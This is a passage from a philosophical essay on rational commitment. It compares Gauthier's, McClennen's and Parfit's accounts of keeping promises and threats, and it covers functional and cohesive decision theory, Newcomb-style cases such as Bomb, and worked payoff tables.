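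The argument still applies to the threat game, although pursuing the thief is against the swearer's interest rather than against morality. Kavka mentions a small country that could deter an invader by being disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. His papers make a stronger case for outside support than Schelling's catalogue did. Schelling's buyer might sincerely resolve to stop at $16,000 and fail to convince the seller, but if Kavka is right, a rational buyer who understood his own position could not sincerely make that resolution.

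### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen distinguishes three ways of choosing over time. A myopic chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether it will want to follow the plan later. A sophisticated chooser forecasts its own later choices, rules out any plan it would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A resolute chooser carries out a plan because it adopted the plan for good reason, even if it would now choose differently without one. A myopic Ulysses would sail towards the Sirens, confident that he would sail past them. A sophisticated Ulysses would have his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses would listen without being tied up and keep to his course.

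The table shows how these choosers do in the promise game when the rival knows how the swearer chooses and using a binding device lowers the swearer's payoff by 0.2.

| Swearer | What happens | Swearer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | It swears to honour but would exploit if trusted, so the rival distrusts | 2 |
| Sophisticated, with no device available | It knows it would exploit, and so does the rival, who distrusts | 2 |
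| Sophisticated, with a device | It pays for the device, the rival trusts, and it honours | 2.8 |
| Resolute | It swears, the rival trusts, and it honours | 3 |

The sophisticated swearer and the resolute one want the same things, and both honour the rival's trust, but the sophisticated one gives up 0.2 solely to protect itself from its own later choice. McClennen argues from this for resolute choice, since the resolute swearer does better even by the standards of the sophisticated one, which rejects that way of choosing. Andreou similarly suggests that giving something up for a device may be "needlessly roundabout". If a rational agent can be resolute, it would need such devices only to make up for lapses in its own rationality.

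The extra 0.2 will not persuade someone who doubts that a rational agent can be resolute. Eve would also have done better if she could have stopped eating Satan's apple after ten pieces, but Arntzenius and colleagues still thought that she was rationally required to eat every piece. McClennen needs a further argument that the resolute swearer is rational when it keeps its oath, and is not merely lucky to have an irrational habit that benefits it.

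### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves her best at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps her side of a mutually beneficial arrangement, provided that she expects the others to keep theirs and that she does better than she would with no arrangement. If people can judge one another's dispositions well enough, they will make arrangements with the constrained maximiser and exclude the straightforward one. Gauthier argues that an agent choosing a disposition purely for its own good would therefore choose constrained maximisation.

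Parfit could agree with all of this. But Gauthier also claims that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) defends this claim with an example adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week after that. Both would do better if they harvested together. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about the neighbour, so once his own crops are in he has nothing to gain by returning the help. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return.

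The farmer therefore needs to be able to give a sincere assurance, and he cannot give one if he thinks he will have sufficient reason to break it. Gauthier imagines an objector who tries to get round this by suggesting that reasons can change in strength. The benefits of cooperating could weigh most while the farmer is giving the assurance, and the cost of helping could weigh most once the neighbour's crops are ready. Gauthier replies that if the farmer knows his reasons will shift in this way, he cannot sincerely give the assurance.

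The objector then proposes Parfit's solution, which is for the farmer to convince himself, falsely, that returning the help is rational. This treats the rationality of an action like the truth of a belief, which doesn't depend on how people form the belief or whether it is useful. Gauthier denies that actions have any comparable standard. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, and an action is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. Deliberating as a trustworthy person does gives the farmer a reason to spend a week in his neighbour's fields, but it also enables him to give the assurance that gets his own crops in, and Gauthier counts both effects.

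Gauthier applies the same reasoning to the toxin puzzle. Suppose the woman could have herself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning, and the billionaire would accept this as proof of her intention. Most people would think a million dollars well worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational to make up one's mind to drink, since that earns the same million without the miserable night. McClennen's point about the 0.2 is the same. Kavka would agree that she should make up her mind to drink if she could, but would still say that she has no reason to drink when the time comes. Gauthier thinks it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers do not generally agree that drinking is rational, and some treat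 the conclusion as a reason to reject Gauthier's theory.

### Comparing the oath with never having sworn

Gauthier does not think that a rational agent must keep every promise. Suppose a woman promises to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the friend will hardly mind, she should break the promise. But Gauthier rejects as too lax the rule that an agent need only keep promises it was rational to make. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object when he should have known that the owner would take $50. The offer was a mistake, so under this rule he could take the object and pay nothing. An owner who expected him to reason like this would refuse to deal with him, and he would lose a purchase that was worth more than $100 to him.

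In Gauthier's solution, the agent compares, at the time of action, how well its life will go if it keeps the commitment with how well its life would have gone if it had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good, the agent keeps it. Otherwise the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and the agent does whatever is best for it now. The buyer pays the $100 because he is still better off than if he had made no offer. The woman prepares for her interview.

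The next table applies this test to the two games.

| Situation | If the swearer keeps its oath | If it had never sworn | Best it can do now | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It swore to honour, and the rival trusted | 3 | 2 | 4 | Honour |
| It swore to honour whatever happened, and the rival distrusted | 1 | 2 | 2 | Exploit |
| It swore to pursue, and the rival took the treasure | −6 | 4 | 4 | Yield |

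Under this test, a trusted swearer compares the 3 it will get by honouring its oath with the 2 it would have had without one, so it honours the oath even though it could get 4 by exploiting. A rival who knows that the swearer reasons this way can safely trust it, so the swearer needs no commitment device.

The second row shows that under the test, even an unconditional promise has an escape clause. If the rival distrusts the swearer, keeping the oath would leave the swearer worse off than if it had not sworn, so the swearer is free to exploit the rival. The promise therefore works just like the conditional vow that Yudkowsky suggested.

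The threat fails the test because pursuing the thief leaves the swearer with −6, whereas without an oath it would have lost its treasure and kept 4. The swearer therefore would not pursue the thief, and the rival can foresee this and take the treasure. Gauthier adds that a swearer that understands the test cannot even make the threat sincerely. He gives the example of two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. When one proposes to stop contributing, the other threatens to let the whole lane decay, although he would rather maintain it alone than have no usable lane. If the first farmer stops anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the second worse off than if he had never made it.

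The test separates the two games because an agent has to make a sacrifice to keep a promise only after the promise has worked, but has to make one to keep a threat only after the threat has failed. The farmer's crops are already harvested when he has to help his neighbour, whereas a swearer whose threat has failed has gained nothing to offset the loss from carrying it out.

### Gauthier's change of mind about threats

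In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier had previously argued that if it was rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, given what the agent knew at the time, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. Suppose the swearer in the threat game expects one rival in ten to defy it. If it makes the threat, it gets 10 in nine cases and −6 in the tenth, an average of 8.4, compared with 4 if it makes no threat. On the 1984 view, the swearer should make the threat and then pursue the tenth rival, even though that rival has already taken the treasure and the swearer gains nothing by pursuing him.

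The earlier view allowed the agent to drop its plan if circumstances were quite different from those it had expected, or if it decided that it had never had good reason to adopt the plan. By 1994 Gauthier thought this was not enough. Even a swearer that fully expected some threats to fail learns, when one does, that making it has left the swearer worse off. He could no longer see how ignoring that knowledge served the agent's aim.

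He acknowledges that the new test also rules out some useful promises. In another version of the harvest, chance decides how much the farmer gains from cooperating. Mutual help has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to him and is otherwise worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Cooperating brings him 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise his help whatever happens. But if he is unlucky, helping leaves him with 0 instead of 5, and under the test he won't do it. The neighbour gets 9 by harvesting alone, 10 if they help each other, and 0 if he helps and gets nothing back. If the farmer will help only when he is lucky, the neighbour can expect 8 from cooperating, which is less than the 9 he gets alone, so he refuses.

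Gauthier responds by letting the agent apply the test to a policy instead of a single promise or threat. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may cost more than it brings in, even counting its effect on the firm's reputation, and yet leave the firm better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose the swearer in the threat game owns many treasures and has a policy of threatening every possible thief. Each threat that works leaves the swearer 6 better off than no threat, and each pursuit leaves it 10 worse off. If two threats have worked and one has failed, the swearer can pursue the thief and still be 2 ahead, so pursuing him passes the test. The policy stops being worthwhile when 37.5 per cent of threats fail, the same failure rate as for a single threat of certain pursuit.

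This doesn't justify what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where one failure would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. If pursuing a thief left the swearer with −1,000 instead of −6, the swearer would need 168 successful threats to make up for one failure. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious example, and Gauthier accepts that rational deterrence has limits he had missed.

The appeal to policies creates a new difficulty. Pursuing the same thief with the same losses fails the test if the swearer made a single threat, but passes if it made the threat as part of a policy. Gauthier can reply that the swearer's actual intentions determine which comparison applies. But it is hard to believe that having had a broader intention gives the swearer a reason to ruin itself over this particular treasure, especially if it could yield this once and keep everything it has already gained from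 the policy.

### Whether the will can undo its own decision

Gauthier assumes that a decision can bind the person who made it. Hobbes had denied this in chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, arguing that anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* (Ferrero 2006) collects several later versions of the worry. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. Back at the tables, he finds that his resolution is now only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. Any past resolution would look the same to him, so he isn't weak-willed. McClennen himself concedes that if an act of will can tie one's hands, another could apparently untie them.

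Scott Shapiro argues that a genuine decision removes the other options. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) tests this view with an office worker called Ulysses, who has to pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to Penelope. He now prefers to go home, but he expects to prefer the bar once his friends call out to him. Elster would advise him to take another route. On Shapiro's view, he only has to decide to go home, and entering the bar is then no longer an option. Verbeek objects that deciding would then always prevent weakness of will. If Ulysses decided to go home and then spent the night drinking, people would accuse him of inconsistency, but Shapiro would have to say that he had never really decided. Verbeek concludes that a decision makes entering the bar irrational but still possible. On this account, the swearer can always revoke its oath, and the important question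 is whether it has any good reason to.

Michael Bratman's theory of planning offers a general reason not to reconsider a settled plan. People have little time and limited information when they act, so they settle questions in advance. Plans would be useless if people reopened them whenever they felt like it, so Bratman holds that rational people stick to a plan unless there is something wrong with it. He adds that they should consider how they will see the matter once the plan is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a case by Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to move up, yet the highest settings are agony. Bratman would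 have him choose a stopping point and keep to it, because he will regret going past it.

The prospect of regret gives Ulysses and people who fail to save a good reason to stick to their plans, but it gives the swearer little reason to keep its oath. A swearer that exploits a trusting rival gets a payoff of 4 and has nothing to regret. The same is true of the woman who has her million and doesn't drink the toxin. Gauthier notes that Bratman disagrees with him about the toxin puzzle.

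Ferrero's reply has a similar limit. He imagines a philosopher who decides to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could ensure that she does by taking a pill that will make her arm jerk, or by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't. If she relies on a genuine decision instead, she spills the ink because she still finds it worth doing on its merits. Ferrero argues that she can rely on her earlier deliberation, without any mysterious force connecting one day to the next, because the reasons behind it have not changed. That seems a good answer to Sartre's gambler, whose reasons for quitting are as strong as ever. But the swearer swore to win the rival's trust, and it already has that trust when the time comes to keep the oath. If an act has to be worth doing on its own merits at the time, the swearer still needs Gauthier's argument.

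Verbeek comes closer to what the swearer needs. He argues that a reason for adopting a plan, such as coordinating with other people, need not be a reason for the planned act. But in his main example, Ulysses decides early because he suspects that he will judge the bar less accurately when he is standing outside it. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive, but expects to feel differently at sixteen, should not resolve to avoid them for life, since he has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse. The swearer has no such reason either, because its preference for 4 over 3 never changes.

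### Whether a good disposition justifies each act

Even if a decision can bind, Parfit can still object that a good reason to acquire a disposition may not justify each act it leads to. The philosopher David Lewis takes this position on nuclear deterrence in *Devil's Bargains*. He agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil, but he stresses that some deterrent intentions are wrong even to form, because they are too risky or unlikely to work. A follower of Lewis could say that the swearer in the promise game does well to become trustworthy but makes a mistake each time it honours a rival's trust.

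Gauthier admits that Parfit's account is consistent. He objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own purpose, since an agent who reasons correctly has to get around its own reasoning to get what it wants. He thinks it would be a mistake to accept such an account when a better one is available. But his own account doesn't entirely avoid the problem. An agent that follows it cannot make an apocalyptic threat, even when sincerely making one would save it from disaster, and Gauthier concedes that no account can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will look best from every point in time. If some self-defeat is unavoidable, Gauthier needs a stronger objection than that Parfit's account involves more of it.

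Andreou suggests that the objection may depend on judging dispositions and acts in different ways. Each can be judged as a whole or at successive moments. As a whole, swearing and honouring the oath brings the swearer 3, while not swearing brings 2, so both the disposition to honour and the act of honouring are justified. Once the rival has trusted the swearer, exploiting that trust brings 4 and honouring the oath brings 3, so exploiting is the better act at that moment, and a disposition to exploit is also the better one to have. The disposition to honour looks right and the act of honouring looks wrong only if one judges the disposition as a whole and the act at that moment.

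A defender of outside support could accept this and judge both at each moment. On that view, the swearer should be trustworthy until the rival has trusted it and untrustworthy afterwards. Gauthier has argued that an agent that foresees this switch cannot sincerely swear the oath. The defender can agree and say that this is why the agent needs a fine for breaking the oath.

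## Keeping a commitment after seeing what it costs

Suppose an agent never swore an oath that it would have sworn gladly if it had seen the need in time. It now faces the situation the oath would have covered, and can see that acting as the oath required would leave it worse off. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the 2017 successor to timeless decision theory, the agent should still act as though it had sworn. Causal and evidential decision theorists think it should take whichever available option is better.

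### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The usual test case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser can see into both boxes. One box holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box after seeing the money in it. In this case, she sees that the $1,000,000 is there.

When both boxes are transparent and the million is visible, a causal theorist takes both, as he does in the original problem. An evidential theorist, who takes one box in the original, also takes both, because she already knows the million is there and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, many of those who favoured one box in the original agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favoured one box when both were transparent. So their reason cannot have been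 evidential decision theory. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calculates what such a commitment is worth if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

| | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
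| Uncommitted CDT or EDT agent | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Agent committed to one box if it is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |

The committed agent still takes the $1,000 if the million is missing. (MacDermott and colleagues' printed formula for the first row gives $10,990 instead of $11,000 because it leaves out the extra $1,000 a two-boxer gets when the million is there.) With these payoffs, the committed agent does better on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent, far below 99 per cent.

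An agent that never made a commitment can also expect $990,010 if it does what it would have wanted to commit to. The predictor forecasts what the agent will do when it sees a full box, and whether the agent does it because of an oath makes no difference.

In the promise game, the swearer also sees the rival's move before responding, and the game works the same way if the rival can predict the swearer's response. If the rival is right 99 per cent of the time, a swearer who would honour the rival's trust averages 2.99, while one who would exploit it averages 2.02.

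### Choosing without updating

FDT differs from causal decision theory in two ways. An FDT agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anyone computes it, including in a predictor's model of the agent. It also judges a response to an observation by how well that response does on average over everything it might have observed. MacDermott and colleagues call the second difference updatelessness, because the agent does not first update its beliefs on what it has seen.

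Comparing six theories separates the two features. The table's last column is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against an exact copy of itself.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | betray |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | betray |
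| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, agents who update on what they see take both boxes, and agents who don't update take only one, whichever decision theory they follow. So a causal theorist could accept that agents should act on oaths they never swore, and an evidential theorist could deny it.

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, for example by taking one box when it sees the million and both when it sees an empty box. But when it sees the million and considers taking both boxes, it considers what would happen if agents like it did that on seeing a full box. The predictor would then probably have left the box empty.

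### The case for leaving the $1,000

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) start from the undisputed point that, given enough warning, both a causal and an evidential theorist would bind themselves to take one box. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Like McClennen's resolute chooser, such an agent also saves the cost of a binding device.

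Parfit and Lewis would reject the step from binding to acting, but Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on an argument from utility, which they think gives the argument from precommitment its force. Agents who follow FDT almost always find the box full, while those who follow CDT or EDT almost always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even a causal theorist should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide the correct theory of rationality from one's children for their own good.

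They also think that a correct theory should endorse its own use. A causal theorist who could change how she makes decisions would stop following CDT in future problems of this kind. An evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold before looking into the boxes, because she expects to choose badly if she sees what is inside. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way.

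The argument from utility depends on which people one compares. Suppose 1,000 people who would take one box and 1,000 who would take both each face the transparent boxes. About 990 of the one-boxers and about 10 of the two-boxers see a million dollars. Among those who see the million, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more, but among everyone who faces the problem, one-boxers leave with far more on average. Both comparisons are correct, so arithmetic alone doesn't settle which should guide someone who has already seen the money. Yudkowsky and Soares choose the comparison across everyone because a person inclined to take both boxes would probably not be looking at a full box.

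Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) will sometimes lose, and will know it at the time. In one example, a blackmailer can run a program that sends her victim a letter demanding $1,000 and, if the victim doesn't pay, publishes a secret that costs the victim $1,000,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 9 in every 10,000 refusers will pay. Refusers then lose $900 on average, while someone who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it gets the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It would pay if her error rate were above one in a thousand.

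### Bomb

Will MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raises the stakes with a case called Bomb. The details below come from a rewritten version by Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. (LessWrong is the online forum where much of the work on timeless and updateless theories first appeared.)

The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes, which a predictor set up before it died. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that would take her a few hours to clean up. The predictor left the left-hand box empty if it forecast that she would take that box on seeing a live bomb in it. Otherwise it put in a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes the box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She sees a live bomb in the left-hand box. She will never meet another agent or predictor,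 so she has no reputation to protect and no later problem to prepare for.

To compare the two standpoints, suppose that the cleaning costs her 1 unit and a painful death costs her a billion.

| | Takes left on seeing a bomb | Takes right on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss before the forecast | a millionth of a billionth | just under 1 |
| Loss once she has seen the bomb | 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

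Before the forecast, she would bind herself to take the left-hand box unless she thought death was about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. People accept risks of death far greater than one in a trillion trillion to save a few hours' work. Once she has seen the bomb, keeping that commitment means burning to death to avoid cleaning up some glitter, but an FDT agent still takes the left-hand box.

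MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle of guaranteed payoffs, which says that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tries to answer this objection. A chooser who leaves a visible $1,000 behind violates the principle, but she still gets a million dollars that her disposition helped to bring her. The person facing the bomb gets nothing in return for keeping to her policy. If both had sworn to keep to their policies, Gauthier's test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, would require the first to honour her oath but release the second from hers.

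The threat game after a theft has the same structure as Bomb. If the rival decides whether to steal using a forecast of the swearer's response that is right 99 per cent of the time, a swearer that would pursue thieves averages 9.84 and one that would yield averages 4.06. A swearer that acts as it would have bound itself to act will therefore pursue the occasional thief who misjudged it, and get −6 when yielding would have given it 4.

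Defenders of FDT answer that the critics have left out the link between the chooser and the predictor. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares this link to the one between a calculator and a person who correctly forecasts what it will display, because both work out the same sum. If the chooser's way of deciding leads her to the left-hand box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left the box empty. But she can see that it isn't empty. One reader of Schmied's post suggested that she should suspect she is only the predictor's simulation of her, and choose left to spare the real person the cleaning. This would give her a reason to choose left, at least if she cares about the real person, but it only works if the predictor used a simulation, and Schmied's version of the case doesn't include one.

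Another reader argued that her choice determines how probable her situation ever was, rather than changing the past. Schmied sympathises with this, but points out that it amounts to claiming that what she sees is almost certainly, in some sense, not real. Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory* how he refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. According to Schmied, he called the recommendation "insane".

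We can learn less from Bomb about what a real FDT agent would do, because the chooser has to be certain that the predictor works as described. Suppose that, before the forecast, she would have put the chance that the predictor is a fraud who plants a bomb regardless of her choice at one in a hundred million. The policy of taking the left-hand box then has an expected loss of about 10, against 1 for taking the right, so even an FDT agent takes the right. No real person could be nearly as sure as the story requires that the predictor isn't a fraud. But critics are entitled to stipulate that certainty, because they are testing a claim about what is rational, and FDT's defenders stipulate near-perfect predictors too.

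### Newcomb's Revenge

In Bomb, an agent does badly in a situation it would hardly ever face. In Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz questions whether one-boxers do better overall by imagining a demon who rewards people for being disposed to take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. The table assumes that both forecasts are correct and that everyone takes both of the demon's boxes.

| What the chooser would do in the original problem | Winnings in the original problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
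|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Someone who faced each problem once would do $1,000 better as a two-boxer. One-boxers come out ahead if the original problem is more common than the Revenge by over 0.1%. If it is ten times as common, one-boxers average about $909,000 per problem and two-boxers about $92,000. So the reply that such demons are rare is a good one if it is true, and they don't have to be very rare.

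In ordinary life, people probably are rewarded for being trustworthy, although a gang recruiting swindlers might reward a disposition to betray trust. The superiority of one-boxers therefore depends on whom they deal with and doesn't follow from the description of Newcomb's problem.

The reply that the demon is unfair comes from the FDT paper. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they grant that no decision theory is safe from such cases. They claim only that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor responds to a forecast of the choice the agent is about to make, but the Revenge is unfair because the demon responds to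 a choice in some other problem.

Schwarz sees no such difference, since each demon pays a million to people it believes to have a certain disposition. The definition of fairness does separate the two cases, but it draws the line where a defence of FDT requires it. A causal theorist thinks that in both cases only the $1,000 depends on what the agent does now. The distinction is also less clear when the boxes are transparent. An agent who finds an empty box has lost the million because of what it would have done on seeing a full one, and it is unclear why that counts as behaviour in the problem at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. They give the example of a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, and they know of no general way to construct an equivalent game for its rivals.

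### Carrying out a plan without deciding

Schwarz would settle the dispute by asking whether the agent really bound itself. If it did, it carries out its plan automatically and makes no choice for a theory of rational choice to assess. If it did not, it still has a decision to make, and Schwarz thinks it should take both boxes.

He also suggests how people come to think otherwise. First they notice that it would be good to bind oneself before a forecast. Then they propose binding oneself in advance for every such problem, including ones nobody has warned them about. Finally they say that the agent should deliberately choose whatever successful agents are disposed to choose, rather than act blindly. He places FDT and a theory by Meacham at this last step.

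Schwarz's answer fits an agent that has made itself unable to change course. It fits less well with the resolute agents that McClennen and Gauthier describe, who deliberate when the time comes and can still do otherwise. If such an agent looks at both boxes, thinks about its earlier resolution and leaves the $1,000, it seems to have made a decision.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham openly takes the last of Schwarz's steps. To keep Eve from eating all of Satan's apple, he proposed that an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. He called this rule committal decision theory in his 2009 draft, and later writers call it cohesive decision theory.

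The rule ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A problem consists of the agent's beliefs and values at the time and the acts available. A strategy is scored by multiplying the value of each way the world might be by its probability if the agent follows that strategy, then adding up the results, using the values and probabilities the agent started out with. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. It needs no willpower, and it need not have planned for the problem or even thought about it before.

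An obvious objection is that an agent should act on what it believes now, not on what it believed at the start. Meacham answers that a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs, so the agent still uses what it has learned. It uses its initial beliefs only to choose between strategies. An objector who replies that a reasonable agent maximises expected value by its current beliefs is assuming the theory in dispute. Meacham thinks this rule for choosing strategies is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers.

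By that standard, Bomb counts directly against him, since most people's intuitions favour the right-hand box. Meacham concedes that his rule has strange results of its own. Under its evidential version, an agent should take only one box when both are transparent, and an alcoholic who likes a bar's atmosphere should go there even though she believes she will probably start drinking. The rule recommends going because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, and it evaluates strategies as though the agent will stick to them. An agent that knows it breaks its oaths would be safer with one of Schelling's devices.

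The rule also doesn't specify which beliefs count as initial. Meacham mentions the agent's actual first beliefs, the beliefs it ought to have had before it had any evidence, and those of an ideal agent in its position. These can lead to different acts. An agent that first believed accurate predictors were almost impossible might have seen no point in binding itself to take one box, while an ideal agent might have seen a reason to do so.

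### A theory of commitment

Schmied proposes separating decision theory, which would study which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which would study what an agent should have bound itself to do. He would no longer treat the updateless part of FDT as a theory of rational choice. He invites readers to commit as soon as possible to doing, from then on, whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. Someone who makes this general commitment will act almost exactly as FDT recommends, without having to believe that her choice affects the past or that it is rational to burn to death.

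In Schmied's retelling of Bomb, the chooser thinks taking the left box makes no sense. She lunges for the other box, stops, and takes the left one because she cannot bring herself to betray her past self. Schmied thinks people can really commit themselves in this way, much as someone can get up early by telling himself to the night before. He leaves it as an empirical question whether anyone could do so with a bomb in view.

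He calls the general commitment tautologically good, which seems too quick. It may be trivially true that one would benefit from having made beneficial commitments, but that does not tell anyone which commitments are beneficial or how to make them binding. One of his readers asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 out of every $10 he was asked to share. Schmied would say that the purpose of commitment theory is to work out such details.

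Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, objected that the proposal gives up too much. Dai argued that what is rational is part of what one should do, and did not want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a better account, on which one should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that he meant the proposal as a way to start conversations with sceptics, and that one could also describe decision and commitment as two facets of rationality. Dai worried that this would win converts but cause lasting confusion about the concept. Schmied himself thinks the view ultimately fails. In his series of posts *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he uses it as a starting point for defending the metaphysical claims that it was meant to avoid.

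### Disputes about a word and disputes about what to do

The table sets out what each view implies for a chooser who sees the million in the transparent box.

| | If she bound herself before the forecast | If she never bound herself | How the view describes leaving the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | one box | one box | a rational choice |
| Cohesive theory (evidential version) | one box | one box | a rational choice |
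| Schwarz | one box | both boxes | carrying out a plan, without choosing |
| Commitment theory | one box | both boxes | loyalty to an earlier self |

The views agree about what a chooser who bound herself will do, and agree that she did well to bind herself. They disagree only about whether to call her conduct rational. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog insists in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that decision theories are about which decisions are rational, not which dispositions are worth having. A critic replied that he was winning the argument by definition. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Schmied quotes, also thinks much of the dispute is about what "right" means and what decision theory is for.

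Even so, the word "rational" may affect how well people keep their commitments. Schmied's chooser almost takes the right-hand box because she believes that taking it is rational. Someone who thinks it rational to keep her commitments has one less motive to look for a way out, and a rival who can tell that she thinks this has more reason to believe her.

The second column shows a disagreement about what to do. According to FDT, a chooser who first hears of the problem when she is already looking at the million should leave the $1,000, while Schwarz thinks she should take it. Commitment theory also gives her no reason to leave it, since she has made no earlier commitment. Schmied thinks this difference hardly matters for people, because nobody was predicting their behavior in enough detail before they made the general commitment. It could matter for an agent that a rival had studied closely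 before the agent made its commitment.

Schwarz and Schmied also disagree about whether to make the general commitment in the first place. Schwarz would want to know which demons exist, and evidence about that could change either man's mind. Such evidence would not settle the dispute about a chooser who never bound herself, because she and her critics can agree on every probability and payoff and still disagree about whether she should judge her options by what she expected before she looked or by what she now sees.

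## What the rival must know about the oath

An oath can change the rival's choice only by changing what he believes the swearer will do, but he does not have to be certain. In the promise game, let *p* be the probability he assigns to the swearer honouring. If the swearer has vowed to honour regardless of his choice, he expects 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from trusting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from distrusting, so he trusts when *p* is above 1/2. If it has vowed to honour only if he trusts, distrusting gives him 2 for certain, so he trusts when *p* is above 1/3. In the threat game, he leaves the treasure alone when he thinks the chance of pursuit is above 1/3.

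An oath therefore achieves nothing unless it moves the rival's estimate across the threshold. If people already think a swearer is 60 per cent likely to keep a promise, raising that to 99 per cent gains the swearer nothing in the promise game.

Some rivals will not respond to any oath, and how much this hurts the swearer differs between the two games. If a share *q* of rivals defies the threat of certain pursuit, the swearer averages 10 − 16*q*, which is better than swearing no oath only when *q* is below 0.375. If a share *q* distrusts any promise, the swearer averages 3 − 2*q* with an unconditional promise, which is better than no oath only when *q* is below 1/2. With a promise to honour only if trusted, the average is 3 − *q*, which is never worse than the 2 the swearer gets without an oath. A swearer who is unsure whether anyone will believe the oath can therefore safely make the conditional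 promise, but not the threat.

### How accurate a forecast has to be

A rival who cannot inspect a binding device may still forecast what the swearer will do. The table shows how accurate his forecasts must be before keepers do better on average than breakers, assuming he is right with probability *a* about both. It includes Parfit's case, in which a driver finds a man dying in the desert and takes him to town only if he predicts that the man will pay him $1,000 on arrival. The man values his life at $1,000,000. In the promise game, the keeper honours his promise only if he is trusted.

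| | Average for a keeper | Average for a breaker | Keeping pays if *a* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1,000,000*a* | 1,000,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000 | 0.5005 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 999,000*a* | 1,000,000(1 − *a*) | about 0.50025 |
| Promise game | 3*a* + 2(1 − *a*) | 2*a* + 4(1 − *a*) | 0.667 |
| Threat game | 10*a* − 6(1 − *a*) | 4*a* + 10(1 − *a*) | 0.727 |

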